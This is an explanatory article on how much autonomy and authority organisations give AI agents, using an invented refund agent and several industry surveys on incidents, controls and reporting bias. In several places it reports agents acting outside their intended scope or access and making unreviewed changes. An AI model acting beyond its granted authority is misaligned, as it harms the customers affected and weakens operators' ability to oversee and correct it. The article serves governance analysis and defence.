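# AI agent autonomy, unexpected outcomes, and matching governance to delegated authority

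## What it means to give an AI agent authority

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions, through software tools, to reach a goal. The most common use so far is software development, but agents also answer customers, sort email and check that computer systems are running. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide how much it may do before a person looks at the result. Some surveys find that organisations whose agents have more freedom also report more errors or security incidents. Those organisations could give their agents less freedom, or they could keep the freedom and govern it differently, with better records, tests and limits. The right choice depends on where the errors come from and on what the survey respondents were counting, because "autonomy" and "incident" have several meanings in this field.

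Many firms have already given AI agents authority, deliberately or otherwise. In a late-2026 survey of 3,600 business decision-makers for the consultancy Avanade, 59% said their conversational AI and virtual agents could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). The managers were describing their own teams, so the figure measures what they believe their AI can do without human review or approval.

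There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found vendors using the word for anything from a system that answers a single prompt to one that handles customer support over many steps. It is useful to define an agent as a system that works in a loop, in which it gathers information, acts, observes what happened and then decides what to do next. A system is an agent in this sense if it looks up a customer's order, applies the shop's refund policy, sends the money and checks that it arrived, but not if it only explains the policy.

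### Capability, autonomy and authority

Take an invented retailer that builds an agent to handle refunds. It could deploy the agent in three versions:

- The drafting version reads a complaint, looks up the order and proposes a refund, which a member of staff approves or changes before any money moves.
- The small-refund version pays refunds of up to $50 by itself and passes anything larger to staff.
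- The full-access version pays refunds of any size and can also edit customer accounts, for instance to change an address or a loyalty balance.

All three versions run on the same model and are equally good at reading complaints, so they have the same capability, meaning what they can do. Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person approving or directing each step, and it is low in the drafting version and high in the other two. Authority is what the organisation permits the agent to do: the systems it can reach, the actions it may take and the limits on them. The small-refund and full-access versions have equal autonomy over a $30 refund, because nobody reviews it in either case, but the full-access version has much more authority.

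An AI agent, like an employee, may be able to do a task and still need approval to do it. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) draw this comparison in *Separating Capability from Permission* and describe two agents that their employer, ExxonMobil, gives less autonomy than they can handle. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could complete whole repairs unsupervised, but a person approves the consequential steps because a bad repair can corrupt other systems that use the data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company lets it only advise, because nobody can reverse a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is installed in a well. Permission, unlike capability, also depends on the setting. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots and other autonomous systems, points out that a machine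 able to run a warehouse unsupervised should not automatically get the same freedom in a care home.

Autonomy can also change while capability stays the same. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks the user to approve each action unless the user turns this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The agent's longest uninterrupted runs also grew smoothly across several model releases. If capability alone determined the length of those runs, it should have jumped with each new model.

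An agent can therefore have a great deal of autonomy and very little authority. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It may run in the background all day without supervision, but it can damage almost nothing. The paper contrasts it with an agent that has many tools and stops to ask its user for feedback. The paper's term for the dimension other than autonomy is "agency", which is close to the part of authority that concerns access. Anthropic found real cases of both sorts when it had its own model score nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, from 1 to 10, for autonomy and for risk. Automated checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records for a user averaged 3.2 and 4.4. Risk is only a rough stand-in for authority, and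 the scores are a model's estimates from a partial view of each deployment, but they suggest that how closely people supervise an agent is a poor guide to what it can affect.

Other writers define these terms differently, which matters when comparing their claims. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses "autonomous" only for an agent over which nobody retains authority. That excludes a self-driving car whose owner sets the destination and can override the trip, as well as all three of the retailer's versions. Zheng and colleagues combine the closeness of human supervision and the breadth of the task into one scale. Keeping these separate is more useful for the retailer because it has two ways to make the small-refund version safer. It can lower the $50 cap, which reduces authority, or have staff approve every payment, which reduces autonomy. Lowering the cap makes some customers wait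 longer, while requiring approval for every payment delays all of them and means the retailer also pays for the staff time.

Authority has to be specific to be enforceable. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes that each grant name the resource, the permitted operation, any limits on values, an expiry date, whether the agent may pass the permission on, and what approval it needs. For the small-refund version, a grant might let the agent use the payments system to refund existing orders, up to $50 each, until the end of the current quarter. The agent could not pass this permission on to other agents and would need staff approval for larger refunds.

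Writing "never refund more than $50" into the agent's instructions is a much weaker measure. If the retailer's payments system would accept a $500 refund from the agent, the cap holds only as long as the model follows its instructions. Instructions influence what the model proposes, but a separate system has to decide which proposals go through. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a research agent that can write a valid order to a stockbroker, although its permissions forbid placing one.

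### Kinds of unexpected outcome

An unexpected outcome is a result the organisation did not intend. The term covers several kinds of event, each counted in its own unit.

| Kind | Example with the refund agent | What a count of it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | The agent works out a $45 refund on a $25 order | Answers or tasks |
| Action outside the remit | The agent changes a customer's address when its job was only to pay refunds | Actions |
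| Incident | The $45 goes out and the retailer loses $20 | Events that caused harm or needed a response |
| Near miss | A clerk spots the $45 before payment | Events that someone or something caught in time |
| Withdrawal from service | The retailer switches the agent off | Agents or projects |

A high count of unauthorized actions, mistakes, incidents or withdrawals does not imply a high count of the others. An agent that changes an address without permission may still enter the right address. An agent can stay within its authority and still cause an incident if that authority was badly defined. A retailer may withdraw an agent because it costs too much to run, even if it has never made a serious mistake.

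Changing an agent's autonomy can also move the same mistake from one row to another. In the drafting version, the $45 refund is a near miss or a routine correction that nobody records. In the small-refund version, it falls under the cap, so the agent pays it and it becomes an incident. Zheng and colleagues describe a general threshold of autonomy above which a failure is an unwanted action rather than bad advice. A firm that gives its agent more autonomy can therefore see incidents rise even though the model makes exactly as many mistakes as before.

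Official definitions of an incident also differ. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared them in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. They found that the OECD, the intergovernmental body whose wording many others borrow, counts only events in which harm occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes "near harm". The OECD has a separate term, "hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to an incident (*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). The EU's AI Act defines only a "serious incident", which means such things as death, serious damage to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A retailer that overpaid forty customers by $20 each would almost certainly have no serious incident to report. Sidhu and colleagues also list as unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If a single misread discount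 code caused all forty overpayments, the retailer could defend counting one incident or forty.

One survey shows how much counts of out-of-scope actions, harm and withdrawn projects can differ. Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, questioned 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents, commissioned the work. According to TechInformed, 65% reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. This is not a rate of harm, because it combines the 29% who reported a measurable impact on the organisation with the 36% who reported a near miss. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that firms had paused indefinitely or discontinued 30% of pilot projects. Security worries were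 a major factor in slightly under half of those, so the 30% is not a failure rate for agents either.

### Observability, validation and controls

If an organisation decides to govern an agent's freedom rather than remove it, it has three kinds of work to do.

Observability is the ability to find out, from records and live signals, what an agent did and why. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish between using it to notice that something has gone wrong and using it to reconstruct the cause afterwards. A list of completed payments is not enough to reconstruct the cause, because investigators also need to know what the customer wrote, which records the agent consulted, each action it took, and whether anyone had recently changed its instructions or permissions. Automated alerts miss many incidents. In an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather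 than monitoring software had reported 38.3% of the cases. In the Cequence survey, just over 46% of respondents could not easily produce a full record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days. A firm in that position may have had incidents it does not know about and therefore cannot report in a survey.

Validation means gathering evidence that an agent does its task well enough for the authority it has or will get. If the retailer runs its agent on a thousand old complaints and compares the proposed refunds with the correct ones, a good result supports letting the agent pay small refunds, but not letting it edit accounts, which it never did in the test. *ARC* proposes granting a system each higher level of autonomy only after more hours of supervised operation, a lower rate of human intervention and more dependable fallback behaviour when something fails. Some tasks are much easier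 to validate than others. Zheng and colleagues could check the data-repair agent's work against an independent record of what the data should be. They had no such check for the engineering adviser's work, which was one reason they limited the adviser to giving recommendations.

Controls are measures that prevent, limit, stop or reverse an agent's actions. The $50 cap is a control, and so is a switch that suspends all payments. The most basic control is least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires. It is also widely neglected. In Cequence's own announcement of its survey, 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but 33% set agents up with least privilege. Controls applied after an agent has acted are called rollback. This can mean undoing the agent's changes, such as restoring a customer's old address, or withdrawing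 the agent from service, which stops further damage but does not repair earlier damage.

All three should grow with authority. A wider grant lets the agent do more kinds of harm, and if the agent is also highly autonomous, no one reviews its mistakes before they take effect. *ARC* states that the evidence an operator needs should rise with every step up in autonomy. The research firm Gartner gives companies similar advice. In May 2026 remarks reported by IT-Online, it argued that firms tend to treat agents as either locked down or fully trusted. It said heavy controls on simple agents slow useful work and push staff into building unapproved ones, while light controls on more autonomous agents invite security and compliance failures. For an agent that can only read data and show results to the person who asked, Gartner considers restricted data access, user logins, usage logs and basic testing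 sufficient, according to ITPro's *'One-size-fits-all' agent governance sets enterprises up to fail*. So far the principle rests mostly on reasoning about how failures happen, and much less on measured differences between firms that follow it and firms that do not.

Mitchell and colleagues argue for giving agents less freedom. From a review of agent products and earlier research, they conclude that risks to people increase as users cede control, while some of the benefits do not increase to match. The ban they propose is narrower than their paper's title suggests, covering only systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They prefer "semi-autonomous" systems that leave people some control. Even the full-access refund agent would fall outside the ban if it worked only through a fixed set of payment and account tools. The retailer therefore has a reason to be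 wary of each increase in an agent's authority, but still has to work out which increases are worthwhile.

The drafting version needs little beyond restricted access to orders, a log of its proposals and staff who read them. Before letting the agent pay $50 by itself, the retailer needs a cap inside the payments system, a test on past cases and an alert for unusual runs of refunds. The full-access version needs all of that, plus a separate test of account changes and a copy of each account saved before the agent changes it.

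## What surveys report about autonomy and unexpected outcomes

No published survey appears to compare how often agents get something wrong in organisations where they do more without a person's approval and in those where they do less. That comparison would help show whether more autonomous agents cause more trouble. The nearest surveys compare organisations on something related, such as how much access their AI has, how many of their agents they can monitor and stop, or whether they want to drop human review. Another counts problems among companies that deployed AI quickly.

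A survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, found that 13% of organisations used only fully autonomous agents and 64% used them alongside less autonomous ones. The Avanade survey asked managers whether their AI could act without routine review. These answers show what firms have deployed, but they are evidence about the effects of autonomy only if they are compared with errors or incidents at the same firms.

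### Access and security incidents

Teleport (2026) reports the largest gap between groups of firms. Among organisations whose AI systems had more access than they needed, 76% reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that gave their AI only the access it needed (least privilege). The figures come from interviews with 205 senior security and infrastructure leaders, which Eleven Market Research conducted in December 2025 at organisations with between 500 and more than 10,000 employees. Teleport, which commissioned the interviews, sells software for controlling what people and machines can log in to.

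Teleport announced this as "4.5x more security incidents", but the survey found that 76% of over-privileged firms reported an incident, compared with 17% of other firms, and 4.5 is the ratio of those percentages. A firm with one minor incident counts the same as a firm with fifty. The figures support the claim that over-privileged firms were much more likely to report an incident, but they don't show how many more incidents those firms had.

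The announcement does not give the sizes of the two groups, but they can be estimated from its other figures. Across the whole sample, 59% of respondents had experienced or strongly suspected an AI-related security incident. Rates of 76% and 17% average out at 59% if the first group makes up about 71% of the sample, or roughly 146 organisations with over-privileged AI and 59 with least privilege. This assumes that every organisation fell into one of the two groups and that both rates include suspected incidents, as the 59% does. The estimate is close to the 70% of respondents who told Teleport that their AI systems had more access than a human in the same role. Teleport may have used that answer to identify the over-privileged group.

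If the estimate is right, the 17% represents about ten organisations. With a random sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. That is still far below 76%, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. How the two groups differed is more important, and here the survey is about access, not autonomy.

The refund agent shows that an agent can have broad permissions but little autonomy, or the reverse. If the retailer runs the drafting version on an administrator's login because that was the quickest way to connect it to the order system, the agent is over-privileged, even though a member of staff approves every refund. The small-refund version might only have permission to pay up to $50 on existing orders. Teleport's comparison would then put it in the least-privilege group, even though nobody reviews its refunds. A survey of many such retailers could find more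 incidents among the closely supervised agents than among the autonomous ones.

Teleport also asked how often AI made changes to infrastructure without human oversight, which is closer to a measure of autonomy. This happened at least once a month in 43% of organisations, and another 7% did not know how often it happened. The announcement does not give a separate incident rate for those organisations, though that rate would have been more useful for judging autonomy than the comparison Teleport publicised. The survey also covers AI systems in general. Only 79% of organisations were deploying or evaluating agents, so about a fifth of the sample had none, and some of the incidents may have involved other kinds of AI.

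In Teleport's *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), the incident rate was 20 percentage points higher among organisations that let AI log in with static credentials, meaning passwords or keys that stay the same until someone replaces them. The rate was 72% among organisations that were confident in their AI deployments and 33% among those that were not. It was 84% in financial services and 79% among companies that sell software as an online service.

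Teleport concluded that access predicted incidents better than the sophistication of the AI or the maturity of the organisation did. Its chief executive, Ev Kontsevoy, put it more strongly: "It's not the AI that's unsafe. It's the access we're giving it." The published figures are not enough to support that, because each one compares organisations on a single factor, and the same organisations may be confident, over-privileged and dependent on static credentials. If so, the gaps of 59, 39 and 20 points partly overlap. Teleport also sells a remedy for excess access, which gives it a reason to emphasise that factor. Confidence is an even less direct measure of autonomy than access is, although a confident firm may well let its AI do more.

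### Dropping human review

VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, asked much more directly about autonomy by asking whether respondents' organisations let agents make changes in production (the live systems that staff and customers use) when the changes have passed automated tests but no person has reviewed them. It surveys its readers and panel members every month about how reliable their agents are, and had 157 respondents in June 2026, 108 in July and 140 in August.

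Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported the August answers. Of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% either allowed some unreviewed changes already or were building systems to allow them within a year. In July it had been 75%. The 56% combines two quite different groups:

- 32% already allowed unreviewed changes, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes.
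- 24% were building towards it.

A further 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

The retailer belongs to the 56% if it runs the drafting version today and plans to let the agent pay small refunds next spring. A clerk still approves every refund, so none of the retailer's current errors can come from a lack of review. Comparing errors at autonomous and supervised firms would require using the 32%, about 38 organisations in August.

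The fall from July to August is hard to interpret because VentureBeat surveyed different people each month, and they chose to take part. Among respondents with the final say on buying AI, the share allowing or building towards unreviewed changes also fell, from 88% to 61%. The overall fall is therefore not explained by the August sample having more of these respondents (53%, against 44% in July). But there were only about 48 of them in July and 74 in August, even before excluding those whose organisations had no agents.

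Other answers suggest that the two samples differed in more than seniority. The share using OpenAI's own tools for evaluating AI rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which is very fast for companies to change their software. The share expecting spending on human review to grow more than other spending on reliability hardly changed, from 31% to 30%, although twice as many respondents now intended to keep human review. Plumb considers the drop in willingness a meaningful shift among the organisations surveyed, but warns that it may not hold for the wider market. The August respondents were more cautious than the July respondents, but this does not show that any particular company changed its mind.

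In VentureBeat's survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI before deploying it said that at least one agent or feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that affected customers in the previous 12 months. The question covers features built on language models as well as agents, so a shop's faulty product summaries would count even without an agent. As with Teleport's rates, one failure in a year counts the same as one every week.

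In the July wave, the firms where failures had got past testing were also the most eager to remove human review. Of the survey results here, this one comes closest to connecting autonomy with unexpected outcomes. But the failures had already happened while much of the autonomy was still only planned, so the result cannot show that removing review caused them. It does show that firms do not necessarily become more cautious about autonomy after such a failure.

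### Controls and incorrect actions

The consultancy and accounting firm EY grouped firms by their controls over agents, which came closest to grouping them by what happened when an agent made a mistake. *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (EconoTimes, December 2026) reports the results of the survey, which EY and the research firm Oxford Economics conducted among 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. Six percent of respondents said their organisations could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems with them and recover from those problems, a combination EY calls an "agentic chain of control".

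EY asked organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action whether they had prevented every such action from taking effect. Of those with the full set of controls, 77% had, compared with 62% of those without it. For the refund agent, this would mean stopping every wrong payment before the money left. The figures therefore reflect how well organisations caught mistakes before they took effect, not how many mistakes their agents made.

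A success rate of this kind also depends on the number of attempts. A retailer whose agent proposed two wrong refunds last year could more easily have caught them all than one whose agent proposed two hundred. The group with full controls is also small, at about 105 organisations, and they assessed their own controls. Even so, a 15-point difference is more than chance would usually produce with groups of this size.

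The organisations with full controls were also more willing to give their agents freedom. EconoTimes reports that 54% of them would let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the others. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46% and 24%. These more willing organisations were also better at stopping incorrect actions, which suggests that greater freedom does not always mean worse outcomes. The evidence is weak, because the survey measured willingness to delegate rather than actual delegation and shows only an association. But it does suggest that a comparison of autonomous and supervised agents should also record each firm's controls.

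EY's respondents reported that agents could make or approve material business decisions at 41% of organisations, initiate financial transactions at 21%, and sign and execute contracts at 19%. These permissions would make a good basis for comparing outcomes. For example, one could compare the share of payments that were incorrect at organisations whose agents can initiate payments with the share at the rest. This would require counts of payments and errors, which are much harder to collect in a survey than yes-or-no answers.

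The survey also shows the problem with defining an outcome too broadly. In the previous 12 months, 99% of organisations had at least one agent problem or near miss that required someone to intervene or repair something. Only about 18 reported none, and EY did not assess how severe the incidents were. Nearly all firms answered yes, whether their agents were very autonomous or closely supervised, so the question could not distinguish the two groups even if one had far more problems or far worse ones.

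### Deploying at speed

The research firm Vanson Bourne conducted the Avanade survey of 3,600 managers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, across seven sectors. Pogorelec reports that among companies that had deployed or scaled AI quickly, 46% had security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems, and 25% could no longer see, control or keep track of what their agents were permitted to do.

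Pogorelec gives no equivalent figures for the companies that moved more slowly, so these figures do not show whether moving fast led to more problems. If 46% of the slower companies also had such problems, speed made no difference, and if 60% did, the fast companies were doing better. Other percentages from the same survey cannot replace the missing figures. For instance, 32% of respondents believed that people were using AI in ways their compliance team would not approve of, but this measures what managers suspect, so the difference between 46% and 32% has no meaning.

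Even a proper comparison would measure how quickly companies deploy agents, not how much autonomy the agents have. The retailer could launch the drafting version in a week with little testing, or spend a year testing the full-access version before letting it pay anyone. A company in a hurry may give its agents more freedom, but it may also skip tests, copy existing permissions without checking them or leave staff untrained. Any of these shortcuts could cause a compliance problem even at a firm where people approve every action.

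The Avanade survey did measure autonomy, but its answers are hard to use. The share of managers who said their AI could act without routine review barely varied across the five categories, from 59% for conversational AI and virtual agents to 54% for standalone tools that write text or code. One would expect a larger difference between an agent that can complete a process and a tool that drafts an email. The managers may have understood acting without routine review in quite different ways, or may have been describing their company's general attitude to AI. Asking whether a person approved each of the last hundred payments would have left less room for interpretation.

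*AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports on a separate EY survey in the United States, in which 47% of senior AI decision-makers knew that their organisation had bypassed governance processes to deploy AI faster. If bypassing is also common among the fast companies in the Avanade survey, some of their problems may come from skipped checks. Neither survey reports how many of the firms with problems had skipped checks.

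### Why prevalence is not a comparison

The US survey is mainly useful for measuring how common AI incidents and autonomous systems are. EY questioned 202 senior AI decision-makers at publicly traded companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue and published the results in September 2026. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 36% had already had an AI incident with material negative effects. EconoTimes adds that 91% used agentic AI, and that 85% of those users had some systems working without real-time human involvement.

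EY (2026) announced the results under a headline about autonomous AI outpacing oversight. Put side by side, a high rate of autonomy and a high rate of incidents look like cause and effect. But they could describe different companies. Imagine 100 companies, of which 85 let some systems run without real-time human involvement, 15 do not, and 36 have had a serious incident. All of the following are consistent with those totals:

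| How the 36 incidents fall | Rate among the 85 with unsupervised systems | Rate among the 15 without |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 36% (31 companies) | 33% (5 companies) |
| Only where systems run unsupervised | 42% (36 companies) | 0% |
| At every company without unsupervised systems | 25% (21 companies) | 100% (15 companies) |

The first row would mean that autonomy made almost no difference, the second that it was closely tied to incidents, and the third that supervised companies fared much worse. The third is far-fetched, but it is consistent with the two percentages. Knowing which companies had the incidents would show which row is right. It would not show whether an unsupervised system was involved in each incident, because a company can have an autonomous agent in one department and a serious mistake by a supervised one in another.

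Reported prevalence also depends heavily on what a survey counts. EY's two surveys found 99% when the question covered any agent problem or near miss needing intervention, and 36% when it covered AI incidents with material negative effects. The samples also differ, but the wording alone could explain much of the gap. Teleport's 59% includes strongly suspected security incidents, and VentureBeat's 61% includes any failure that reached a customer after passing internal tests. These four figures can't be ranked as measures of how dangerous AI is.

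Firms also cannot report incidents they never noticed. According to Neely, 98% of the companies in the US survey had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% could not detect unauthorised agents running in their systems. Of the companies that put deployments through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems, some of which would presumably have stayed hidden without it.

### The comparisons side by side

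Only some of these surveys compare groups of organisations, and only VentureBeat's July result connects a measure of autonomy with a failure. The last column of the table shows what each survey measured instead of autonomy or alongside it.

| Survey | Groups compared | Outcome | Difference | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleport | Over-privileged AI and least-privilege AI | At least one AI-related security incident, possibly including suspected ones | 76% against 17%, or 59 points | Access |
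| Teleport | Static credentials and other credentials | The same | 20 points higher with static credentials | Access, specifically how AI logs in |
| Teleport | Confident organisations and others | The same | 72% against 33%, or 39 points | Confidence |
| VentureBeat, July | Firms with and without a customer-facing failure after passing tests | Wish to remove human review | Stronger among firms with failures | Autonomy, much of it planned |
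| VentureBeat, via Plumb | July and August respondents | Unreviewed production changes, existing or planned; no measure of error | 75% against 56%, or 19 points | Autonomy, much of it planned |
| EY and Oxford Economics, via EconoTimes | Organisations with and without full controls | Stopping every incorrect action before it took effect | 77% against 62%, or 15 points | Controls |
| Avanade, via Pogorelec | None; fast deployers only | Security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems | None available; 46% of fast deployers | Speed |
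| EY US, via Neely | None | AI incident with material negative effects | None available; 36% overall | Prevalence |

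## How to read the correlation

Suppose a survey did compare the two groups directly and found more errors at firms whose agents act without approval. Autonomy could be the cause, since nobody would have checked the agents' work before it took effect. The result could also appear if those firms used their agents more, noticed more of their errors, had weaker controls or gave their agents harder work. The errors might have come before the autonomy, or respondents in the two groups might have known different things about their firms. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but firms could collect data to test each one.

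### Exposure

Exposure is the number of tasks or actions in which something could go wrong. In many surveys, firms report whether they had any incident in the past year, and a firm that gives its agent more work has more chances to have one.

Suppose that each task goes wrong with probability p, and that one error does not make another more likely. A single task then goes right with probability 1 − p, and n tasks all go right with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error is what remains:

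1 − (1 − p)^n

If the retailer's agent gets one refund in every 1,000 wrong, p is 0.001. The chance of at least one error is 9.5% over 100 refunds and 86.5% over 2,000. A survey of many retailers using this agent would find an error at about one in ten of those that handled 100 refunds and almost nine in ten of those that handled 2,000. Asking only whether any error occurred can even make a bad agent look better than a good one. An agent that gets one refund in 100 wrong but handles only 50 a year has a 39.5% chance of at least one error, less than half that of the far more reliable agent that handles 2,000.

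Human approval limits how much work an agent can do. A clerk who spends two minutes on each refund can approve about 200 in a working day, while an agent that pays small refunds without approval could pay that many in minutes. A retailer that drops the approval step will probably send its agent more work, and is then more likely to report an incident even if the agent's error rate stays the same.

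The formula ignores that errors often come in batches. If a misread discount code always produces forty overpayments, an average of one error per 1,000 refunds means one batch per 40,000 refunds. The chance of any error in 2,000 refunds is then only about 5%, but a batch affects forty customers when it happens.

*The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), a McKinsey survey of 1,993 people in 105 countries, found that the firms gaining most from AI also reported more trouble with it. Of respondents whose organisations used AI, 51% reported at least one negative consequence in the past year. The rate was higher among 109 "high performers", who attributed at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit to AI and described its value as significant. Their organisations had deployed twice as many uses of AI as others, which could produce a large gap by itself. If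 an ordinary firm has a 51% chance of at least one negative consequence, a firm with twice as many equally risky uses has a chance of 1 − 0.49², or 76%. McKinsey published the direction of the gap but not its size, so it is unclear whether high performers had more or less trouble per use of AI.

The next edition, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,719 people but gave no figures on negative consequences. It found that high performers were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling up agents in most business functions, so the difference in exposure probably remains.

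Dividing errors by tasks tests for exposure. If heavy use explains the whole gap between autonomous and supervised agents, the two groups will have the same number of errors per 1,000 tasks. No survey here reports that figure, but IBM (2026), which sells AI systems and consulting, at least counted incidents instead of asking whether there had been any. The 2,000 technology executives it surveyed reported an average of 54 agent incidents in the previous year, meaning unintended or harmful events that a person had to correct. Their organisations expected to have 1,661 agents each by 2027, a 38% increase (IBM Institute for Business Value, *Redefining the tech leader's mandate*, 2026), which implies about 1,200 at the time, or roughly one incident a year for every 22 agents.

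According to the same IBM study, each agent makes hundreds or even thousands of decisions a day. At 100 decisions a day per agent, 54 incidents a year would be one for every 800,000 decisions, an implausibly low error rate. Most errors were probably trivial, unnoticed or uncounted.

Counting incidents per agent rather than in total can also change a comparison a great deal. IBM found 25% fewer incidents at organisations that build control into their AI systems, and these organisations deployed 16 times as many agents as those relying on manual governance. If both figures compare the same two groups, the organisations with built-in control had about 95% fewer incidents per agent. The per-agent figure is still only a rough guide, since one agent may do a thousand times as much work as another.

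### Detection

Surveys count only the errors that firms found, which may be a small share of the errors their agents made. If one retailer's agent pays 100 wrong refunds a year and staff discover 60 of them, while another's pays 200 and staff discover 40, the first retailer reports more errors even though its agent made half as many. So if firms that give agents more autonomy also watch them more closely, autonomy could correlate with reported errors even if more autonomous agents don't make more errors.

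The best-known result that detection might explain comes from a survey by Sinch (2026), which sells customer-messaging infrastructure to firms. Sinch surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers at large enterprises in ten countries in January and February 2026. Among organisations that had deployed an AI agent to communicate with customers, 74% had withdrawn one because of a governance failure, most often a leak of personal data. Among those that described their guardrails as fully mature, the figure was 81%.

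Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) attributes the higher figure to better monitoring. The company argues that firms with mature guardrails notice failures that others miss, and that some firms reporting no withdrawals may not know that anything went wrong. But Sinch's chief product officer, Daniel Morris, also used the 81% to argue that better governance is not enough, since the most mature teams would otherwise withdraw fewer agents. These readings don't fit together well, because if the extra withdrawals come from better monitoring, they are not evidence that governance is failing. Sinch also has a commercial interest in Morris's conclusion that firms need better communications infrastructure, since it sells that infrastructure.

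The 81% has other possible explanations. Sinch asked whether a firm had *ever* withdrawn an agent, so firms that started earlier had more time to do it. In financial services, a firm's likelihood of being at the most advanced stage of deployment doubled with each step up in guardrail maturity, which suggests that firms with mature guardrails also had more exposure. A careful firm may also withdraw an agent over a fault that another would tolerate. Greg Carlucci, an analyst at Gartner, told CX Dive that the high rate was almost a positive sign, because some problems only appear once customers start using an agent.

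To test Sinch's explanation, independent reviewers could read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations from each firm and count the errors, including any the firm had missed. If Sinch is right, firms with mature guardrails will have no more errors per 1,000 conversations than other firms, but will already have found a larger share of them. Firms could also plant errors in their systems and see how many their staff and monitoring software catch.

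Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, ran into the same problem in hospitals. She expected nursing units with better leadership to make fewer medication errors, but found the opposite. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, describes how investigators tracked errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals for six months and found between 2.3 and 23.7 per 1,000 patient days. Units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had higher error rates, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Because these were rates, unit size could not explain the result.

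Edmondson could partly test whether detection explained the correlation, because the investigators had found errors in more than one way. For errors known only because staff had volunteered them, the correlation with coaching was 0.79. For errors that also turned up in a review of patients' charts, it was 0.31, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with eight units. Another researcher, who had not seen the error figures, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. That ranking closely followed the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

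Edmondson concluded that staff in better-led units were more willing to report errors. She could not show that they made fewer errors, because her data did not separate errors made from errors detected. Her study makes Sinch's explanation plausible but does not confirm it for AI agents, where much of the detection depends on software rather than on whether people feel safe reporting errors.

### Missing controls

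Firms that give their agents a lot of autonomy may also have weak controls, and the weak controls, rather than the autonomy, may cause the incidents. For example, 80 of 100 high-autonomy firms might have weak controls, compared with 20 of 100 low-autonomy firms. If 70% of firms with weak controls and 20% of firms with strong ones have incidents, regardless of autonomy, then 60 of the high-autonomy firms and 30 of the low-autonomy firms would have incidents.

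| | High-autonomy firms with an incident | Low-autonomy firms with an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Weak controls | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Strong controls | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All firms | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

A survey that reported only the bottom row would show that autonomous firms were twice as likely to have an incident. But autonomy makes no difference in this example, and removing it from the 80 firms with weak controls would not prevent any incidents. Statisticians call this confounding, which happens when a third factor affects the outcome and is also more common in one of the groups.

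The test is to compare firms whose controls are equally good, as the first two rows do. This only works if the survey measures controls accurately, and most surveys rely on firms to describe their own. If half of the firms with weak controls said theirs were strong, 60 high-autonomy firms would claim strong controls, including 40 that didn't have them, and 32 of the 60 (53%) would have incidents. Among low-autonomy firms, 90 would claim strong controls, and 23 of them (26%) would have incidents. The survey would appear to have taken controls into account, but would still show about twice the incident rate among high-autonomy firms.

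Firms seem to overrate their controls. Harness, which sells tools for building and releasing software, asked 700 organisations that run agents how confident they were about testing, security, inventory, cost and rollback. Between 74% and 77% were confident in each. 75% said their agents were secure end to end, but only 23% had a dedicated security layer for agents in use. Firms might secure their agents in other ways, and Harness has an interest in finding a shortfall. Still, the similar results across all five areas suggest that respondents were expressing a general attitude more than assessing each area separately.

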